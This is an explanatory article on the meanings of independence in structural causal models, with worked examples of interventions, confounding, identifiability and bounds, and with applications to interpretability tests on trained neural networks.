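# Independence assumptions in structural causal models, and how to test causes that are dependent

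## Structural causal models and the several meanings of independence

A structural causal model, or SCM, describes a system by a set of equations, one for each modelled variable, and a probability distribution over the variables that the equations leave unexplained. SCMs are mainly used to predict what happens when someone sets a variable from outside the system, such as when a health authority gives a drug to every patient or a researcher overwrites a number in a running computer program. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework its current form. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2016) traces the framework's forerunners to genetics, econometrics, electrical engineering and the social sciences.

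People who work with structural causal models use "independence" to mean at least five different things. Anyone running or judging a causal test needs to know which meaning a given claim relies on, because a test can satisfy one and violate another. No version of the theory requires variables to be independent of each other before anyone may intervene on them, though it is easy to get that impression.

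### The equations and the graph

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM by four components:

- exogenous variables, written U, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, written V, whose values the model's equations determine;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from some of the other endogenous variables (its parents) and from its own exogenous inputs;
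- a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables.

Each equation is a one-way assignment. If a model contains "barometer reading ← air pressure", a change in pressure moves the needle, but moving the needle does not affect the pressure. In an acyclic model, no variable affects itself, even indirectly, so the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others. Bongers and colleagues show that models with cycles may have no solution or several, and that an intervention can remove an existing solution. Everything below concerns acyclic models.

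The graph of an SCM has one node per endogenous variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. When the same exogenous variable appears in two equations, Bongers and colleagues draw a two-headed arrow between the corresponding endogenous variables.

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues has three endogenous variables: a symptom Z (hypertension), a drug X and survival Y, each either 0 or 1. There are four exogenous variables. One of them, U_r, records whether the patient has a natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of patients have. The others, U_z, U_x and U_y, stand for remaining sources of variation and equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. The equations are:

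- Z ← 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1, otherwise 0. Only resistant patients show the symptom, and most of them do.
- X ← Z if U_x = 1, and the opposite of Z if U_x = 0. Doctors nearly always give the drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from the rest.
- Y ← U_r if X = 1. If X = 0, a resistant patient survives when U_y = 1 and a non-resistant patient survives when U_y = 0.

The graph has arrows Z → X and X → Y, and a two-headed arrow between Z and Y because resistance appears in the equations for both. In observational data from this population, 74 percent of the treated patients survive, compared with 32 percent of the untreated.

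### Setting a variable with do

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and P(U) unchanged. Economists had the idea first. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to Haavelmo's 1943 work, and Strotz and Wold wrote in 1960 of "wiping out" an equation. The operation assumes that one can replace an equation without changing the others. Some authors call this assumption the independence of mechanisms, but it is a condition on the equations and does not concern whether the variables vary together.

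In the drug model, do(X=1) means that every patient gets the drug, whatever the symptom. A patient then survives exactly when U_r = 1, so survival is 25 percent. Under do(X=0), survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40 percent. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average. Treated patients in the records still do far better than untreated ones, because doctors give the drug mostly to resistant patients, who make up 74 percent of those treated and for whom it works.

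The same equations also imply that, among patients who went untreated and died, about 2 percent would have lived had they received the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no experiment could measure this percentage directly, since nobody can revive the patients and treat them.

None of these calculations required independent exogenous inputs. The symptom and survival equations share the input U_r, so their exogenous inputs are dependent, but do(X=1) still has one definite result. Bareinboim and colleagues' definition explicitly allows shared exogenous inputs and arbitrary dependence among the exogenous variables. They call a model Markovian only if the exogenous inputs of different equations are independent, and call the wider class semi-Markovian.

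Some definitions look stricter. Certain textbooks give each equation its own noise variable and require the noise variables to be jointly independent, which restricts the definition to the Markovian case. Bongers and colleagues also write the exogenous distribution as a product of independent parts, but they let one exogenous variable enter several equations, so their definition is as general as one that allows dependent exogenous variables. To put a model with dependent exogenous variables in this form, one can bundle the dependent ones and treat each bundle as a single variable. The bundles are independent of each other, and the dependence appears in the graph as a two-headed arrow instead of in the exogenous distribution.

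The do-operator also applies to endogenous variables that depend on each other. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, of which an observer sees only the sum X and the difference Y. X and Y are dependent. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference must be 0, whereas without knowing the sum, a difference of 0 has probability one in six. The intervention do(X=2) corresponds to the observer misreporting the sum as 2 on every throw. The dice fall as before, so the difference is still 0 one time in six. X therefore has no effect on Y, although knowing X can determine Y. The intervention also produces combinations that never occur naturally, such as a reported sum of 2 with a difference of 5. Both works define do for any set of endogenous variables, with no condition on how those variables relate to each other.

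### Five things called independence

A small system of coin tosses illustrates how the five meanings of independence differ. Two candidate causes, A and B, take the values of two fair coins, U_A and U_B, each of which is 0 or 1. The outcome is Y ← A + B + U_Y, where U_Y is a third fair coin. To learn the effect of A, an experimenter tosses a fourth coin and sets A to its result. All five independence properties hold in this system, and setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises Y by 1. Each of the following examples changes one part of the system so that one property no longer holds.

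Exogenous independence is the assumption that the exogenous inputs of different equations are mutually independent. If U_Y is the same coin as U_A, this assumption fails but the other four properties still hold. In records of the undisturbed system, Y is then higher by 2 on average when A = 1, because the coin raises Y by 1 through A and by 1 directly. The experimenter who sets A with a separate coin avoids this confounding and finds the correct effect of 1.

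An experiment relies on a different property. An intervention variable represents the outside decision to set A, such as the result of the experimenter's coin toss. It must be independent of the causes that affect Y by some route other than A. Bareinboim and colleagues describe randomisation as replacing the treatment's natural equation with a source of randomness that is uncorrelated with every other variable in the system. Suppose the experimenter instead sets A = 1 exactly where U_Y = 1, as a doctor might offer a new treatment to the patients who look strongest. The estimated effect is then 2. The system itself is unchanged, so the other four properties still hold.

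Two variables that someone may want to set, A and B, are causally independent if setting either one never changes the other. Variables can be statistically independent without being causally independent. Suppose A is 0 or 1, and a fair coin U_B is tossed independently of A, with B ← A after heads and B ← 1 − A after tails. Changing A then always flips B, but the two are statistically independent in observational data because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A. The causal dependence still matters in individual cases. If Y ← A + B, changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y by 2 after heads and leaves it unchanged after tails.

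Two observed variables A and B are statistically independent when knowing A does not help to guess B. This is the only kind of independence that fails when A and B both copy a third variable C, which is set by a coin toss. A and B are then always equal in the records, but setting one does not change the other. In these records, an outcome Y is 2 higher when A = 1 than when A = 0. More records could not show how much of that difference is due to A and how much to B, because the combination A = 1, B = 0 never occurs. Setting A to 1 in a case where C = 0 produces that combination and shows that changing A alone raises Y by 1.

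Two causes A and B do not interact when the effect of A on Y is the same whatever the value of B. People describe such causes as "acting independently", but the absence of interaction is a property of the outcome's equation, not an independence assumption. If the equation becomes Y ← A × B + U_Y, with A and B separate coins as at the start, setting A to 1 rather than 0 raises Y by 1 when B = 1 and does nothing when B = 0. The two causes are statistically and causally independent, yet they interact. In the previous example, where both copied C, they were perfectly correlated but did not interact. Interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement, since effects that multiply on one scale add on a logarithmic scale.

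The table below lists what different claims about A, B and Y require. For claims from an experiment, "other causes" again means causes of Y that do not act through the variables the experimenter sets.

| Claim | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Y would have a certain distribution under do(A=a), computed from known equations and a known P(U) | None of the five | All five |
| A has a certain effect on Y, estimated from records with adjustment for A's parents | Exogenous independence, or a weaker condition that rules out confounding; enough variation in A at each value of its parents | Statistical independence of A and B, causal independence, absence of interaction |
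| A has a certain effect on Y, read from records as a plain difference | Exogenous independence; statistical independence of A from the other causes of Y, leaving out those that A itself changes | Absence of interaction |
| A has a certain average effect on Y, measured by an experiment | An intervention variable independent of the other causes | Exogenous independence, statistical independence of A and B, causal independence, absence of interaction |
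| A has a certain effect while B keeps its natural value, measured by setting A alone | The same, and A must not change B | Exogenous independence, statistical independence of A and B, absence of interaction |
| Setting A and B together has a certain effect | Intervention variables that are jointly independent of the other causes | Exogenous independence, statistical and causal independence of A and B, absence of interaction |
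| The separate effects of A and B add up to the effect of setting both | An intervention variable independent of the other causes in each experiment; causal independence; absence of interaction | Exogenous independence, statistical independence of A and B |

Only the row for a plain comparison of records lists statistical independence of A and B as a requirement. Dependence between two causes is a serious obstacle for someone who can only observe the variables, but it is mostly harmless for someone who can set them. An experimenter needs to worry more about whether one cause changes the other and whether their effects are additive.

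### A trained network read as an SCM

The top row of the table is of little use in a hospital, where nobody knows the equations, but for a trained neural network the equations are fully available. Such a network is a program that turns a list of input numbers into an output through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the results of the one before, using constants that training has fixed. Several works treat this program as a causal model. One of them, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), uses SCMs to represent both neural networks and ordinary symbolic computations, and a variable in the model may be an entire layer.

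*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability research can claim, describes a network's layers in a form that is almost an SCM already. The activations of layer 0 are the input x, the activations of each later layer l are a fixed function of those of layer l − 1, and the output y is the activation of the last layer. In SCM terms, the input comes from outside, each layer has an equation, and the arrows run from earlier layers to later ones. The variables can also be individual units, each with its own equation, or what Joshi and colleagues call features, each a subspace of the activations at some layer.

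The network's computation is deterministic, so the input fixes every activation and no layer has its own noise term. (If a language model picks its next word at random from the probabilities it has computed, that draw is one more exogenous variable, after the last layer.) For this reason *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a general theory for comparing networks with simpler causal models, leaves out probability. Probability is needed when a tester measures averages over many inputs, and P(U) is then the distribution from which the inputs come. Whether exogenous independence holds depends on which proper SCM of the network the tester chooses. It holds trivially if the whole input is one exogenous variable that enters only the first equation, but it fails if every pixel of a photograph is a separate exogenous variable, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

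Hidden activations in a network can be statistically dependent but causally independent. Suppose the input x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, two hidden units compute h ← x and k ← 2x, and the output is y ← h + k. Across inputs, k is always twice h because the units share an input, but neither is a parent of the other, so they are causally independent. On input 3 the network computes h = 3, k = 6 and y = 9. The intervention do(h=0) on that input leaves k at 6 and gives y = 6. A tester can set any activation to any exact value by overwriting it in memory before the next layer reads it. No input produces the pair h = 0, k = 6. The intervention is still well defined, but that does not settle how much the network's behaviour in this state reveals about how it normally works.

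Causal independence usually fails for units in different layers. An activation in layer 2 is a function of the activations in layer 1, so setting a layer 1 activation will usually change the layer 2 activation.

Unlike a patient, a network can be tested with and without an intervention under identical conditions. A tester can run the same input twice, once untouched and once with an activation overwritten, and compare the two outputs. Every other cause of the output is the same in both runs, so random assignment is unnecessary. It becomes necessary again if the tester overwrites activations on one group of inputs and compares the average output with that of a different group. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about claims for a single input. They hold that overwriting an activation supports conclusions about average effects over the tested prompts, but that a claim about what one prompt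 would have produced also requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. For one run with one stated replacement, the network's own equations supply that model. Their caution matters when somebody extends the result to other prompts, or restates it in terms of human concepts such as honesty, for which nobody has the equations.

### Ablation and interchange interventions

Most causal tests on hidden activations take one of two forms. The first, ablation, replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The replacement can be a fixed number (usually zero), the activation's average over many inputs, or its value on a randomly drawn input (resampling). In the toy network, y is normally 9 on input 3. Replacing h with zero changes y to 6, replacing it with its average of 2 changes y to 8, and resampling it gives 7, 8 or 9, depending on the draw.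 Because the size of the effect depends on the replacement, a report of an ablation effect should state which replacement was used. A small effect does not prove that the activation was unused, since other activations may carry the same information.

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input chosen by the tester. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as swapping a representation created for one input into the model while it processes another. The tester runs the network on a source input and records the activation, then runs it on a base input with the activation set to that value. With base input 3 and source input 1, an interchange on h sets h to 1, leaves k at 6 and gives y = 7. The network produces each swapped-in value by itself on some input, whereas it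 may never produce zero. However, the swapped-in value and the remaining activations may still form a combination that no input produces.

A tester can also swap a combination of activations instead of a single one. *Causal Abstraction* defines distributed interchange interventions, in which the tester translates the activations into new coordinates by a reversible map, swaps one of those coordinates, and translates back. In the toy network, the new coordinates can be the sum h + k and the difference h − k. These are 9 and −3 on base input 3, and 3 and −1 on source input 1. Swapping only the sum gives h = 0 and k = 3, and the output becomes 3, the same as for input 1. Swapping only the difference gives h = 4 and k = 5 and leaves the output at 9. The output therefore depends only on the sum, which looking at either unit alone would not show.

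In a real network, nobody knows the right coordinates beforehand. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) learns them by using a simple causal model of the task as a hypothesis. This model guides the search for groups of orthogonal directions, one group for each of its variables. The paper measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

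## Checking whether the exogenous variables are independent

Exogenous independence matters most to people who have data on a system but cannot intervene on it. If the exogenous inputs of different equations are independent, anyone who knows the graph can compute the effect of any intervention from the data, as long as the data include the relevant combinations of values. If the inputs are dependent, the same computation can be badly wrong, and often the error cannot be detected from the data.

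### What independence provides

In an acyclic model, we can number the endogenous variables V_1, …, V_n so that parents come before their children. Each variable has an equation V_i ← f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i contains the values of its parents and U_i is its exogenous input. We can derive a formula for interventions from these equations in three steps.

1. By the chain rule of probability, the joint distribution equals P(v_1) × P(v_2 | v_1) × … × P(v_n | v_1, …, v_{n−1}). This holds for any variables in any order and involves no causal assumption.
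2. The variables before V_i depend only on the inputs U_1, …, U_{i−1}. If U_i is independent of those inputs, the earlier variables carry no information about U_i. The factor for V_i is then simply the probability that f_i(pa_i, U_i) equals v_i, and it shortens to P(v_i | pa_i). This is where the derivation uses exogenous independence.
3. The intervention do(V_k=x) changes only the equation for V_k, so the factor for V_k drops out and the others stay as they were.

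The result is

P(v | do(V_k=x)) = the product of P(v_i | pa_i) over all i except k, with V_k set to x.

Bareinboim and colleagues call this the truncated factorisation. Every term on the right-hand side can come from records.

In step 2, independence removes the non-parents from each factor and guarantees that the frequency of v_i among cases with parent values pa_i is also the frequency that the equation would produce if someone set the parents to those values. A model with only X → Y has no non-parents to remove, and P(x) × P(y | x) is a correct factorisation of any distribution over X and Y. But if the exogenous variables are dependent, P(y | x) may not describe what the equation for Y does when someone sets X.

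The formula also requires the right graph. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chains X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, in which each variable copies its parent except for occasional, independent flips. The exogenous variables are independent in both chains, and the two can generate identical data. If a tenth of the copies flip at each link, do(X=1) makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain. In the second, X has no effect on Y, so the probability stays at 0.5.

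### An example with dependent inputs

Let X be 1 if a student takes an optional course and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the student passes it and 0 otherwise. The equations are X ← U_X and Y ← X AND U_Y, where U_X is 1 if the student wants to take the course and U_Y is 1 if the student could pass it. Each equals 1 with probability 0.5, but the two agree with probability 0.9, because students mostly choose courses that suit them. Both are 1 for 45 percent of students and both are 0 for 45 percent. Another 5 percent want to take the course but couldn't pass it, and 5 percent could pass it but don't want to take it.

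| Question | Quantity | Inputs agree with probability 0.9 | Inputs independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of those who took the course passed? | P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| How many would pass if everyone had to take it? | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How many of those who stayed out would have passed? | Probability that Y would have been 1 had X been 1, among cases with X=0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

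Each answer is the share of students with U_Y = 1 in a different group: those who wanted the course, all students, and those who did not want it. With independent inputs, this share is the same in every group, so all three answers are equal. With dependent inputs, truncated factorisation still returns P(Y=1 | X=1), which is 0.9, when the right answer for all students is 0.5. If a college made the course compulsory because of its 90 percent pass rate, half of its students would fail.

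This is confounding, expressed as a dependence between exogenous variables. Someone who knows the equations and the joint distribution of U_X and U_Y can still compute all three numbers, as in the table.

Bundling U_X and U_Y into one exogenous variable leaves the problem in place, because that variable then enters both equations. For this reason, Bongers and colleagues call an acyclic model Markovian only if each exogenous variable has at most one child. Someone checking a model whose exogenous variables are independent by definition should therefore look for exogenous variables that enter more than one equation.

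### Measuring the common cause

The most informative response is to find out why the inputs agree and add the reason to the model. Let L record whether the student's school taught the subject, as half of the schools did. Suppose U_X and U_Y are each a copy of L, flipped independently with probability e. They agree if neither or both are flipped, so (1 − e)² + e² must equal 0.9, which gives e ≈ 0.053. With L as an endogenous variable, the remaining exogenous inputs are the one that determines L and the two that determine whether each copy is flipped. These are independent, and the model is Markovian.

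If the records contain L, truncated factorisation works again. It amounts to adjusting for L:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 | X=1, L=1) × P(L=1) + P(Y=1 | X=1, L=0) × P(L=0).

Among students who took the course, about 94.7 percent of those from schools that taught the subject pass, compared with 5.3 percent of those from other schools. Half of all students come from each kind of school, so the answer is the average of these two rates, 0.5. The unadjusted pass rate among students who took the course is higher, at 0.9, because nearly all of them came from schools that taught the subject. Weighting the two rates by the schools of students who did not take the course gives 0.1, the answer to the third question.

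How well adjustment works depends on how accurately L is measured. Suppose the records misstate a student's school type in one case out of ten, at random. Adjusting for the recorded value then gives about 0.80, so a measurement that is 90% accurate removes only about a quarter of the error. This is because a student who took the course and whose record shows L = 0 is more likely to have a wrong record than to actually have L = 0. Adjusting for "school background" therefore does not necessarily restore independence between the exogenous variables.

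Grouping X and Y into one variable also removes the dependence between equations, but then we can't use the model to study the effect of X on Y.

### When the common cause stays hidden

If nobody has measured L, the analyst can omit it and draw a two-headed arrow, or bidirected edge, between X and Y, which makes the model semi-Markovian. Drawing the arrow requires no assumption about the number of exogenous causes the two equations share or their distribution. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out unobserved confounding between X and Y.

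The joint distribution still factorises, but the factors can condition on more variables. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' graphs, a variable E has a single parent D and a two-headed arrow to C, and C has a parent A. The factor for E is P(e | d, c, a), whereas in a Markovian model it would be P(e | d). C's value is evidence about the exogenous input it shares with E, and knowing A helps to separate that input's effect on C from A's.

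The useful question is then whether an effect is identifiable, meaning that all models with the same graph and the same distribution of records agree on it. The effect of X on Y is not identifiable if the graph has both X → Y and a two-headed arrow between them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this with a pair of models in which X copies a fair coin U. Both models use the same rule for Y when X equals U, but when X differs from U, Y is always 0 in the first model and always 1 in the second. X always equals U in the records, so no number of records could show which model is right. Under do(X=1), X differs from U half the time, and the probability that Y = 1 is 1/8 in the first model and 5/8 in the second.

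Other effects survive hidden confounding. Suppose the college gives every student a placement test before enrolment, and the result Z reveals exactly what U_Y used to stand for, so that Y ← X AND Z. Students may see the result before choosing, and their choice may also share hidden causes with it. The graph has arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y and a two-headed arrow between Z and X. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the effect of X on Y is identifiable in this graph, in three steps:

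- Split P(y | do(x)) into the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)).
- Replace P(z | do(x)) by P(z), because X does not affect Z.
- Replace P(y | do(x), z) by P(y | x, z), because among students with the same Z nothing but the effect of X itself links X to Y.

In the example, every student with Z = 1 who takes the course passes and every student with Z = 0 who takes it fails, so the formula gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. This formula is correct despite the two-headed arrow between Z and X. However, the effect of Z on X is not identifiable in the same graph. The test result and enrolment agree for 90 percent of students in the records, but we can't tell from this whether a better result would lead a student to enrol.

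The replacements apply the do-calculus, a set of three rules for dropping an observation, exchanging an intervention for an observation, and dropping an intervention. The rules are complete, so if they cannot reduce an effect to the available data, the effect is not identifiable from the graph and those data. They also yield formulas that are hard to guess. For example, one graph in Bareinboim and colleagues has the chain W → Z → X → Y with two-headed arrows from W to both X and Y. Adjusting for W, for Z or for both does not give the effect of X on Y, but a ratio of two adjusted quantities gives it exactly.

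### Bounds instead of a number

An analyst who cannot identify an effect can still limit it. In the course example, without Z or L, 45 percent of all students took the course and passed. Making the course compulsory would not change their result. Nor would it change the result of the 5 percent who took it and failed. The other 50 percent stayed out, and the records contain nothing about how they would have done. If q is the share of them who would have passed, then

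P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.45 + 0.5 × q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the answer lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The true value of q is 0.1, which gives 0.5.

Such bounds hold however the inputs depend on each other, but they are wide. When X and Y are two-valued, the bounds on the difference between do(X=1) and do(X=0) always span exactly one and include zero, so on their own they can never show that X has an effect. Extra assumptions narrow them. For example, if the college assumes that students who stayed out would have done no better than those who enrolled, q is at most 0.9 and the upper bound falls to 0.9. Each such assumption needs its own defence, but it is easier to argue about than a general claim that the inputs are independent.

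### What data can reveal about unobserved dependence

In the course records, 50 percent of students have X = 0 and Y = 0, 45 percent have X = 1 and Y = 1, and 5 percent have X = 1 and Y = 0. A different model, with independent inputs, produces the same records. In that model, students decide whether to take the course by tossing a fair coin, and 90 percent of students could pass it whatever they choose. Making the course compulsory would then give a pass rate of 0.9. No statistical test on X and Y can tell the two models apart, however many students the college has.

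This limit applies whenever a graph connects every pair of variables by an arrow, because for any distribution of records, some set of equations with independent inputs reproduces it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more broadly that, for almost all SCMs, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions, and experimental data do not determine all counterfactuals (the Causal Hierarchy Theorem).

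Records can provide evidence against exogenous independence when the graph leaves arrows out. In a Markovian model, every variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. Suppose the college makes the course compulsory for a randomly chosen half of the students and leaves the choice to the others. W records the draw, and the equation for enrolment becomes X ← U_X OR W. The graph is W → X → Y, with no arrow from W to Y. If U_X and U_Y were independent, W would make no difference to the pass rate among students who took the course. But 90 percent of the volunteers in the W = 0 group pass, compared with 50 percent of the W = 1 group, so the college can tell that U_X and U_Y are dependent without observing either.

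The test rejects only the combination of the graph and exogenous independence. If students resent compulsory courses and work less, for instance, W would have a direct effect on Y and produce a similar gap. The college has to rule out such a direct effect on other grounds before it can attribute the gap to dependent inputs.

An experiment allows a more direct comparison. Suppose students assigned X = 1 at random pass at a rate of 0.5, while the records show a rate of 0.9 among those who chose X = 1. If X → Y is the only connection between the two variables, the inputs must be dependent. We can also calculate a counterfactual from the two rates. The half of the students who would have enrolled anyway pass at a rate of 0.9, so the other half would pass at a rate of 0.1 if enrolled, since the average is 0.5.

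Agreement between experiment and records is weaker evidence of independence than disagreement is of dependence. Let X copy a fair coin U_X, and let Y equal a second fair coin V, except that Y is the opposite of V when X and U_X are both 1. Y is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 at either value of X, both in the records and in any experiment that sets X. The results look as if Y ignored X and the inputs were independent. But the inputs are dependent because U_X enters both equations, and in every recorded case with X = 1, setting X to 0 would have changed Y. Missing this dependence would not affect an analyst's estimates of average effects, but it would make the analyst's explanations of individual cases wrong half the time.

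Independence is easier to check when the exogenous variables are the input values of a trained neural network, because a tester can measure their dependence directly in the dataset. The check becomes harder when someone builds a causal model of human concepts around the network, because the causes of those concepts are not in the dataset.

### Independence as a sign of completeness

Bareinboim and colleagues, working in the tradition that Pearl founded, equate exogenous independence with the assumption that the diagram contains all the relevant factors. The reasoning starts from the principle that if two variables are dependent and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Exogenous variables have no causes inside the model, so if U_X and U_Y are dependent, the model has left out something that affects both X and Y, as the course model left out the school. If all the exogenous variables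 are independent, the model has left out no such common cause.

A model can be "complete" in this sense even if it omits thousands of causes of Y and lumps them together in U_Y, as long as none of them also affects another modelled variable except through Y. The standard is therefore attainable in principle, and the analyst can work towards it by adding shared causes until the remaining inputs are plausibly independent. Bareinboim and colleagues add that the independence assumption is often too stringent and fails in most real settings.

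The principle has exceptions. Forré and Mooij (2023), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, discuss the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel prizes. Besides causation in either direction and a common cause such as wealth, they list selection of the countries in the data, constraints that tie the two quantities together, measurement error and coincidence. Dependence between exogenous variables can come from the same sources. Suppose wanting the course and being able to pass it were unrelated among applicants, but the college admitted every applicant for whom the two matched and only one in nine of the rest. Among admitted students, the two would agree with probability 0.9, as before. An analyst who looked for a missing common cause would never find one, because the admission procedure creates the dependence.

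Observing that the exogenous variables are independent would support the claim that no shared cause is missing, but merely assuming their independence, or constructing the variables to be independent, would not support it.

### Training a model to have independent inputs

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily the two get confused. It trains a second network to explain a classifier's scores in terms of human concepts, such as "suspicious device" for a classifier that detects fraudulent purchases. This network approximates the classifier's score and arranges the concepts and the score in an SCM. The method requires labelled examples of the concepts and a causal graph, which an expert or a causal discovery algorithm supplies.

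One part of the explainer computes an exogenous value u_k for each concept from the classifier's input. Another part computes each concept from its own u_k and its parent concepts, then computes the score from the concepts. Moreira and colleagues say an explanation is causally valid only if the concepts suffice to account for the classifier's behaviour and the exogenous variables are mutually independent. They argue that if these variables are dependent, some unmeasured variable must be responsible, and interventions and counterfactual analysis become unfeasible.

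They enforce independence during training by the following procedure:

- Collect the exogenous values for a batch of inputs.
- Make a second batch by shuffling each u_k separately across the inputs. This preserves the distribution of every single variable and breaks all dependence between them.
- Train another network, the discriminator, to tell the original batch from the shuffled one. Its outputs yield an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the separate distributions, a quantity that is zero exactly when the variables are independent.
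- Train the part that computes the exogenous values to make this estimate small, while the explainer as a whole learns to predict the concepts and the classifier's score.

Moreira and colleagues tested the method with and without the independence objective, on bird photographs and on a private dataset of online purchases, and found little difference in performance. They defined fidelity as one minus the average absolute difference between the explainer's score and the classifier's. In the version with the same connection strengths for every input, adding the objective lowered fidelity from 94.3 to 93.8 percent on the bird test images and from 96.62 to 96.45 percent on the purchases. In the version that adapts the strengths to each input, fidelity stayed close to 99 percent on both datasets. Concept accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point throughout. All of these differences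 lie within the reported variation between training runs.

These figures measure prediction, and the course example shows why good prediction does not validate the causal claims. Suppose someone trains a model of the form X → Y on the college's records and rewards it for having independent inputs. It can fit the records perfectly by learning that students choose at random and that 90 percent of them could pass. The discriminator would find no dependence, because the learned inputs are independent. But the model would predict a pass rate of 0.9 for a compulsory course, when the true rate is 0.5, because its equation for Y represents the dependence between the true exogenous variables as an effect of X.

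The learned u_k are numbers computed by a network, and they may not correspond to anything that causes the concepts in the world. A low divergence estimate may mean only that the discriminator was too weak to detect the dependence. Moreira and colleagues obtained their graphs from causal discovery algorithms, two of which, PC and ICA-LiNGAM, assume that there are no hidden common causes. If that assumption is false, the graph may be wrong before training starts.

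In the version that adapts to each input, independent u_k do not make even the explainer's own SCM Markovian, because the connection strengths depend on all the exogenous values and on the classifier's score. The same u_k therefore enters several equations, which Bongers and colleagues' definition rules out. The discriminator cannot detect this because it examines only how the u_k vary together, not where the equations use them.

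Moreira and colleagues also overstate their case when they claim that counterfactual analysis requires independence, because their own procedure does not require it. To compute what the score would have been with a concept present, the explainer takes the u_k it has computed for that input, sets the concept and recomputes the score. Every exogenous value is already known, so the calculation works whether or not the values are dependent across inputs. The result describes the explainer, and it also describes the classifier, or the fraud, only if the learned equations are right, which an independence objective cannot establish.

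## Setting several variables at once

When an experimenter sets a single variable, a coin toss is usually enough to choose its values. To learn what each of two or more variables does on its own, the experimenter should also choose their values independently of each other.

A joint intervention do(X1=x1, X2=x2) is well defined even when X1 and X2 are dependent, and Forré and Mooij show that replacing their two equations in either order gives the same result. Difficulties arise when an experimenter carries out many such interventions and tries to divide the effect between X1 and X2.

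### Woodward's conditions on an intervention variable

We can draw an experiment into the graph by adding its intervention variable as a node I, with an arrow I → X. The philosopher James Woodward, in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), worked out what this intervention variable must be like before a change in an outcome Y shows that X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions:

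1. I alone determines X, so the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. No cause that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves every cause of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions are a more detailed version of the earlier requirement that an intervention variable be independent of the other causes of Y. If an experimenter moves a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, storms will still follow low readings, although the needle does not cause them. Tossing a coin to decide where to put the needle removes this correlation between readings and storms.

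Randomisation does not secure all four conditions. If receiving a pill speeds recovery in itself, a coin toss that decides who gets the pill affects recovery even when the drug does nothing. The experimenter has to deal with this separately, usually by giving the control group a dummy pill and not telling patients or doctors who got which. Randomisation also doesn't ensure that patients take the pill they are given.

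Forré and Mooij quote an early proposal for a randomised trial, from 1648. The Flemish physician Jan Baptista van Helmont challenged his rivals to draw lots to divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and other illnesses into two halves. He would treat one half without bloodletting, they would treat the other half as they saw fit, and the loser would pay 300 florins. Drawing lots would have stopped either side from picking the stronger patients, but every patient would have known which treatment they were getting.

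### Interventions that change a second variable

Suppose the yield of a plot of land depends on fertiliser X1 and water X2 according to Y ← X1 + 2·X2 + noise, with all quantities measured from their usual levels. A researcher adds one unit of fertiliser, but it comes dissolved in water, so the plot also gets 0.8 units of extra water. The yield rises by 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 units, and a researcher who attributes all of this to the fertiliser overstates its effect by 1.6 units. This is called a "fat-hand" intervention, because it is like pressing two keys with one thick finger. Choosing the plots at random would not remove this error, because every plot that gets the fertiliser also gets the extra water.

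The yield would rise by the same 2.6 units if the fertiliser were dry but made the soil hold 0.8 units more water. In that case, 2.6 would be the correct total effect of fertiliser, because the extra water lies on the path from fertiliser to yield. The researcher can't distinguish the two cases from the experiment's numbers alone, but can do so by delivering the fertiliser in another way. If dry fertiliser raises the yield by only 1, the extra water came from the delivery.

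### Hard and soft interventions

In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines represent an intervention on X as a node I that has no causes of its own. When I is off, X follows its usual equation. They distinguish two kinds of intervention. A hard intervention, which they call structural, replaces X's equation and removes every arrow into X except the one from I. A soft intervention, which they call parametric, changes how X responds to its causes but leaves the arrows in place.

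Hard and soft interventions each change a single factor of the joint distribution. A hard intervention replaces P(x | parents of X) with P(x | I = on), much as truncated factorisation removes the factor for a variable set to a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with P(x | parents of X, I = on), so X still depends on its parents.

Eberhardt and Scheines use the example of the effect of income on health, where social background influences both. An experimenter could assign incomes at random, but this would be very expensive, and it would be unethical to assign anyone less than they need to live on. Adding $10,000 a year to the incomes of some participants is a soft intervention, because income still depends on background. Some variables may only allow soft interventions. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argues that nobody can give a person a belief that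 is independent of that person's earlier beliefs and experiences.

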